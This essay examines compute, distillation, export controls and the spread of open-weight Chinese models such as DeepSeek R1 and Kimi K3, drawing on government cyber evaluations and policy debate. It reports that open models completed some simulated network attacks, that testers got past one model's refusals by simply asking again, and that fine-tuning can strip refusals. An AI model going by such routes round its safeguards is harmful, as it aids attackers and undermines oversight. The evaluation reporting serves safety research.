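A lab that is short of chips can also benefit from the compute its rivals have already used. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them. Better efficiency closes the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more. Inventing better algorithms probably doesn't help the poorer lab more, because richer labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and they produced the largest advances, including reasoning models. Poorer labs can copy richer labs' methods, but richer labs can also copy theirs, especially when the poorer labs publish them.

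Distillation, in the loose sense now common, means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It mainly helps followers, who have much more to learn from the leader's model than the leader has from theirs. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and guesses that the saving is several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

DeepSeek tried this openly with its own model. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, which Epoch AI counts as about 4 billion tokens. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5%. (A version with 1.5 billion parameters managed only 28.9% and 33.8%.) By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the examples takes:

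6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is less than a four-thousandth of V3's training compute. Nobody could have built such a model from scratch with that little compute. Alibaba had already trained the base model, and DeepSeek had already trained V3 and R1, which produced the examples.

The same reasoning applies to a Chinese company that trains on answers from American models, a practice called distillation. Its FLOP total may accurately count its own operations but still understate the compute its model depended on, because it omits the compute used to make the American models. A company without access to those models would need more compute of its own. Distillation helps a lab follow the leader much more than it helps the lab overtake. Chip controls don't affect distillation, but the leader can make it harder by reserving its best models for itself or for selected customers.

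It is unproven how much DeepSeek relied on distilling American models for the abilities of V3, R1 or V4. The White House, which is in a trade dispute with China, and the leading American labs, which compete with DeepSeek, have accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. The Council on Foreign Relations' page attributes 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. But Epoch AI says that Anthropic accused three Chinese labs and that one of the others, MiniMax, allegedly accounted for at least 10 million exchanges, so the 16 million looks like a total for all three. In January 2025, before Anthropic made its accusation, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took no position on the reports of distillation then circulating.

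### How much compute does a new idea take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) more directly challenges Heim and Huang's claim that efficiency itself requires many chips. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training, that were used in V3 or Meta's open model Llama 3. For each one, he added up the operations behind the experiments in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

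Many of these innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute used to train V3. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, though some of those nine needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

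Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would still have been possible under a compute cap. Capping total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Eight chips running at the same per-chip rate as V3's cluster would have needed 38 years to train V3. A cap that makes frontier training impossible can therefore still allow much of the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

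He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because the hardware they already have is enough. His data has large gaps, which he lists. It covers published successes but not the failed attempts before them, and it often omits later tests of whether an idea works in larger models. It also excludes whatever closed labs keep secret and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

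Failed experiments alone probably don't justify Heim and Huang's claim. V3's final run used as much compute as 5,000 projects the size of FlashAttention, a widely used method for speeding up a model's calculations, so DeepSeek could have run a great many failed projects of that size with the same compute. The compute needed to test ideas in large models supports their claim better. Epoch AI finds that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese labs with little compute to spare, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. They probably wouldn't do so if eight chips were enough. Most likely, a shortage of chips does little to stop researchers from having ideas but slows them in finding out which ones work at scale.

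A follower can skip some of that work too. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, and he thinks even that share is inflated, because companies tend to cite their own work. This may change as research requires more compute. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett expects the median one in 2028 to need around 1,000 H100s if the trends continue. DeepSeek's old A100 cluster alone has about three times that much compute.

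### Banning large training runs

Research that needs little compute is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to stop dangerous models from being built at all. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold. Governments would move every large cluster into monitored data centres, track new chips and inspect one another's sites. Such a ban works only while dangerous models need large clusters and models trained below the threshold remain safe.

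Better algorithms make both conditions harder to meet. If models trained on monitored clusters become more capable, governments can lower the threshold. They have no similarly easy response once a small, unmonitored cluster can train a dangerous model, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks the whole approach probably becomes infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can ever train such a model.

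How long the ban would last depends heavily on how fast training becomes more efficient, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and that the agreement leaves clusters of eight H100s unmonitored. At V3's rate per chip, such a cluster performs about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so training would have to become nearly 1,200 times more efficient before the cluster could train the model in that time. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The ban would last a little over six years at the slowest of these rates and less than two at the fastest.

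Barnett therefore argues that governments would probably also have to restrict research if they wanted the restraint to last more than a few months. The restrictions would cover work that makes AI more capable in general, and work on spreading a training run across many small sites. The eight chips in this example would have been enough for about half of the innovations he catalogued in his earlier study, which helps explain why limits on hardware can't maintain the restraint alone.

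Enforcement might involve tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. Barnett thinks it helps that few people can advance the frontier, because others would notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. AI systems that can do the research themselves would remove that advantage. Research would also become much less open, since such an agreement would presumably forbid publications like DeepSeek's report on V3, which explains in detail how to train a strong model cheaply.

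The plan also depends on nobody releasing a dangerous model's weights. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but anyone with the weights can run it on a few.

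## Does an open-weight Chinese model speed up the race and spread dangerous abilities?

A day after R1's weights became public, Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, warned on LessWrong of "proliferation by default". Many proposals for governing AI assume that only a few organisations will ever have the most advanced systems, because only a few can afford the compute. Hoogland thought R1 undermined that assumption. DeepSeek's method was close to guess and check, which suggested that others could copy it. DeepSeek had also trained small models on R1's answers, and one with only 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several hard mathematics tests. A model of that size runs on a good home computer, which rules about data-centre chips don't cover. Hoogland accepted that training still took industrial amounts of compute, but he doubted that anyone could contain the models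 once they were trained.

One commenter replied that hardware would still matter once everyone had the weights. Whoever owns more chips can run more copies of a model and let each copy reason for longer, which helps a lot in many fields. The commenter conceded that wide access arguably favours attackers over defenders. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon also argued on X that free weights distribute power to the "compute rich" and not to humanity at large.

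Another commenter doubted that the mathematics results were strong evidence of general ability. R1's kind of reinforcement learning needs questions whose answers a program can check, and the commenter saw no clear signs that the gains spread much beyond them. But this limits how a developer can produce the training data, not how easily other models can learn from it. If someone finds a way to generate such data for general skills, small models might learn from it as easily as they did from R1's 800,000 examples. A third participant was puzzled that R1 also wrote unusually good fiction, which no program can grade. Others suggested that this came from DeepSeek's later rounds of training, which included writing samples from V3.

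### How much hardware an open model needs

The strongest open models have since become too large for home computers. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Simon Willison's blog entry *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3 takes 20 of them, compared with nine for R1, which takes up roughly 700 gigabytes. Twenty H100s cost about $500,000 at the early 2025 price. Few hobbyists can spend that much, but plenty of companies and well-funded criminal groups can.

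An attacker doesn't have to buy the chips, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the price of one long attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, but an attacker can afford to run it many times.

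Hoogland has so far been wrong about the size of the best open models, but was largely right that infrastructure wouldn't stop people from using them.

### Hacking with open weights

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the best public evidence. A week after Moonshot announced K3, and before it released the weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking, reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

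K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models did so in six and seven. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for 10 attempts and 90% for 22

Ten runs give only a rough idea of the rate, and the simulated network had no defenders who might notice the first failure. Still, the calculation supports the commenter who said that hardware would keep mattering, since an attacker who can pay for 22 attempts gets much more from the same weights than one who can pay for only one. It is less reassuring about safety, because a criminal could easily afford 22 attempts.

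K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past most of these refusals by asking again. It is also often easy to remove a model's refusals with further training. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, but it loses all of these options when it publishes the weights.

Moonshot tried to limit the ability itself in its next model, K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over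 K3.

That is a small effect, probably because finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, and Moonshot wanted the model to program well. But the company said it aimed only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By its count, the open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7%, and K3.1 Pro would have scored higher without the cuts. Anyone with the weights can try to train the missing material back in.

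Much less is known about biological risk. AISI's comparison covers only hacking, and Mowshowitz complained in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that nobody was running standard tests for biological risk on open models. He put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10%, and the chance that it was a rather serious mistake at about 2%.

### Restricting a model after its release

A government may decide that a model is too dangerous when thousands of people already have it. In January 2025 Mowshowitz didn't want to restrict any released model, but he disagreed with those who thought trying would be pointless. He argued that if hosting a model were illegal, most companies, research labs, cloud providers and individuals would stop. This added friction would end many uses, because the model would be harder to get and carry possible legal consequences. Determined people would carry on, and stopping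 them would take the kind of enforcement states use against terrorism.

Determined people matter most here, and someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon is already prepared to break the law. The users who would obey it include companies that want to keep their data private and researchers whose safety work requires the weights. Friction probably works better against careless use, or against a model that becomes harmful when millions of people run it.

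In July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration might ban advanced Chinese models in the United States. Mowshowitz opposed a ban, although he would consider keeping such models out of critical infrastructure. The White House had earlier considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for any breach. Mowshowitz thought this requirement would have effectively banned hosting and simply sent customers to competitors.

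American policy may also be part of the reason Chinese companies give their models away. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks China tolerates open releases mainly because its leaders don't take advanced AI seriously enough. But he attributes about a quarter of the explanation to ordinary commercial motives, including a shortage of chips for serving customers. That would make open weights partly a by-product of export controls. K3's launch fits that account. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model on their own chips.

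### How far behind are the open models?

Defenders can use the lag before open models catch up with closed ones to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag with an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each open model, the lag is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open model's weights became public.

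| Open model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release, about half of R1's 130-day lag at release. K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag on 3 December includes the 29 days since it was released.

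The first row of the table suggests that DeepSeek was not the first to bring open models close to the frontier. Six months before R1, Meta had released an open model with a shorter lag than R1's. The new development in January 2025 was that a Chinese company had done something similar, with a reasoning model and a small reported budget.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Mowshowitz puts R1 about eight months behind and K3 at least four, with a median guess of six for K3. His estimates are nearly twice Raschka's for both models, perhaps because he discounts benchmark scores that he thinks overstate Chinese models' abilities. But the two agree that the lag fell by about a quarter between R1 and K3. On hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in the models it tested before K3, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. All these comparisons use closed models that companies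 have announced or released, so they miss anything the leading labs have not disclosed.

In December 2025 DeepSeek itself wrote that open models had been falling further behind since R1, as Mowshowitz notes in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* (2025). He judged V3.2 a good, cheap model, strongest at mathematics but well short of the frontier, and was angry that DeepSeek's paper on it didn't mention safety testing. He also cautions that AI now improves faster, so a six-month lag in 2026 may represent as large a difference in ability as an eight-month lag did in early 2025.

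### Two opposite mistakes

In January 2025 Mowshowitz was at least as worried about the US government's reaction to R1 as about the model. He feared that the United States might panic, as it had over the "missile gap" (the false belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles), and rush to build AI smarter than humans without a plan for controlling it. He also feared that it might make the opposite mistake and give up its advantages by dropping export controls and publishing the weights of its best models.

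He found signs of both within days. Altman was bringing releases forward. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed the president was right to rescind Biden's executive order. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies when China would never do the same to its own. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who acknowledged a conflict of interest, wanted to let China buy chips for running models.

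DeepSeek plainly caused some of this. Altman announced his change of schedule in a message about R1, and Mowshowitz later concluded that R1's popular app had also pushed other companies to show users their models' reasoning. But Trump revoked the executive order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can only have given Sacks a better argument for a decision already made. Before the stock market panic, OpenAI and its partners had already announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Morgan Stanley asked around the industry after the panic and heard that plans to buy chips hadn't changed. The race was already well under way, and R1 mostly affected its timing and the way politicians talked about it.

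Neither mistake has fully happened. California passed SB 53 eight months after R1, and the federal government tightened its chip rules again in November 2026. Ball says the Trump administration, which used to champion open-source AI, now has a "de facto licensing regime" for frontier models. The leading American labs still keep their best models closed. But the panics keep recurring. Mowshowitz counts ten times between R1 and K3 when a release revived the idea that China had caught up, and when K3 appeared, Axios announced that China had erased America's lead. Mowshowitz believes such stories have repeatedly swayed policy in Washington. That is plausible, but their influence is hard to separate from that of companies that wanted the same policies anyway.

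### What is a short lead worth?

The strategy post on the EA Forum drew a different lesson from R1, that an international agreement mattered far more than people had thought. Its author had thought the United States was about two years ahead of China and now guessed three to twelve months. Some plans for making AI safe rely on a long lead, which the leading country could use to slow down and solve the technical problems. If the lead is only a few months, a country that slows down on its own might lose it. The author wasn't sure that R1 had made an agreement more likely. Raschka's 130 days, a little over four months, is near the low end of the post's range.

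Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought DeepSeek's success was the wrong reason for people to change their minds about the gap between the United States and China. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he argued that if very powerful AI came soon, American companies wouldn't have good enough security to keep it from China. He expected China to be able to steal models that make AI research ten times faster, and probably models that outperform top human experts. He expected security to hold only for AI far beyond human ability. (He assumed that the United States would steal from China if the positions were reversed.) If both countries end up with the same models, the quality of the models China builds itself matters little, and the main difference is how much compute each country has to run them. Greenblatt therefore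 considered export controls especially important, provided they covered chips for running models as well as for training them.

He did think R1 mattered somewhat, because a capable Chinese industry could put stolen models to use sooner and because R1 made spending on security harder to justify politically. Another commenter asked what would happen if relations turned hostile, and whether a country with a tenth of the compute but five times as many drones would win. This commenter thought the incentive to race was stronger than with nuclear weapons, because a nuclear stockpile costs money to maintain while a stock of AI chips makes money.

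If the lead is short, any delay for safety looks expensive. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to put a number on that expense in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He estimated that the safety tests in laws like SB 53 would cost a company $25 million, against $25 billion to $75 billion for training a model of the next generation, which is a thousandth of the cost or less. People at AI labs told him that staff time and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%, and he allowed another 1% for the next round of laws. Starting from a tenfold American lead in compute:

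10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

Alexander equates a tenfold lead in compute with one to two years. If time gained rises with the logarithm of compute, losing 2% of compute would mean a delay of three to six days. By his figures, China's access to chips matters far more. With no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut that ratio to ten, and openly selling China advanced chips would cut it to about two. He also thinks safety laws might help the United States a little, since SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect their unreleased weights from theft.

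His estimate of the delay seems about right for the laws he discusses. His estimate of a one-to-two-year lead looks too generous, because open Chinese models trail by only two to four months on Raschka's index. Even with a lead that short, a delay of a few days would hardly matter, but the delays from some other safety measures would. The White House's voluntary review of new models takes 30 days, almost half of K3.1 Pro's lag at release, and Moonshot didn't submit K3 for it. Such a review delays a model's release, though, and the lab can continue its research in the meantime.

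The agreement that the EA Forum post hoped for has barely begun. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements. It is hard to credit the talks to DeepSeek, because they came some twenty months after R1 and followed many stronger models. The guardrails give companies in neither country a reason to slow down until their content is published.
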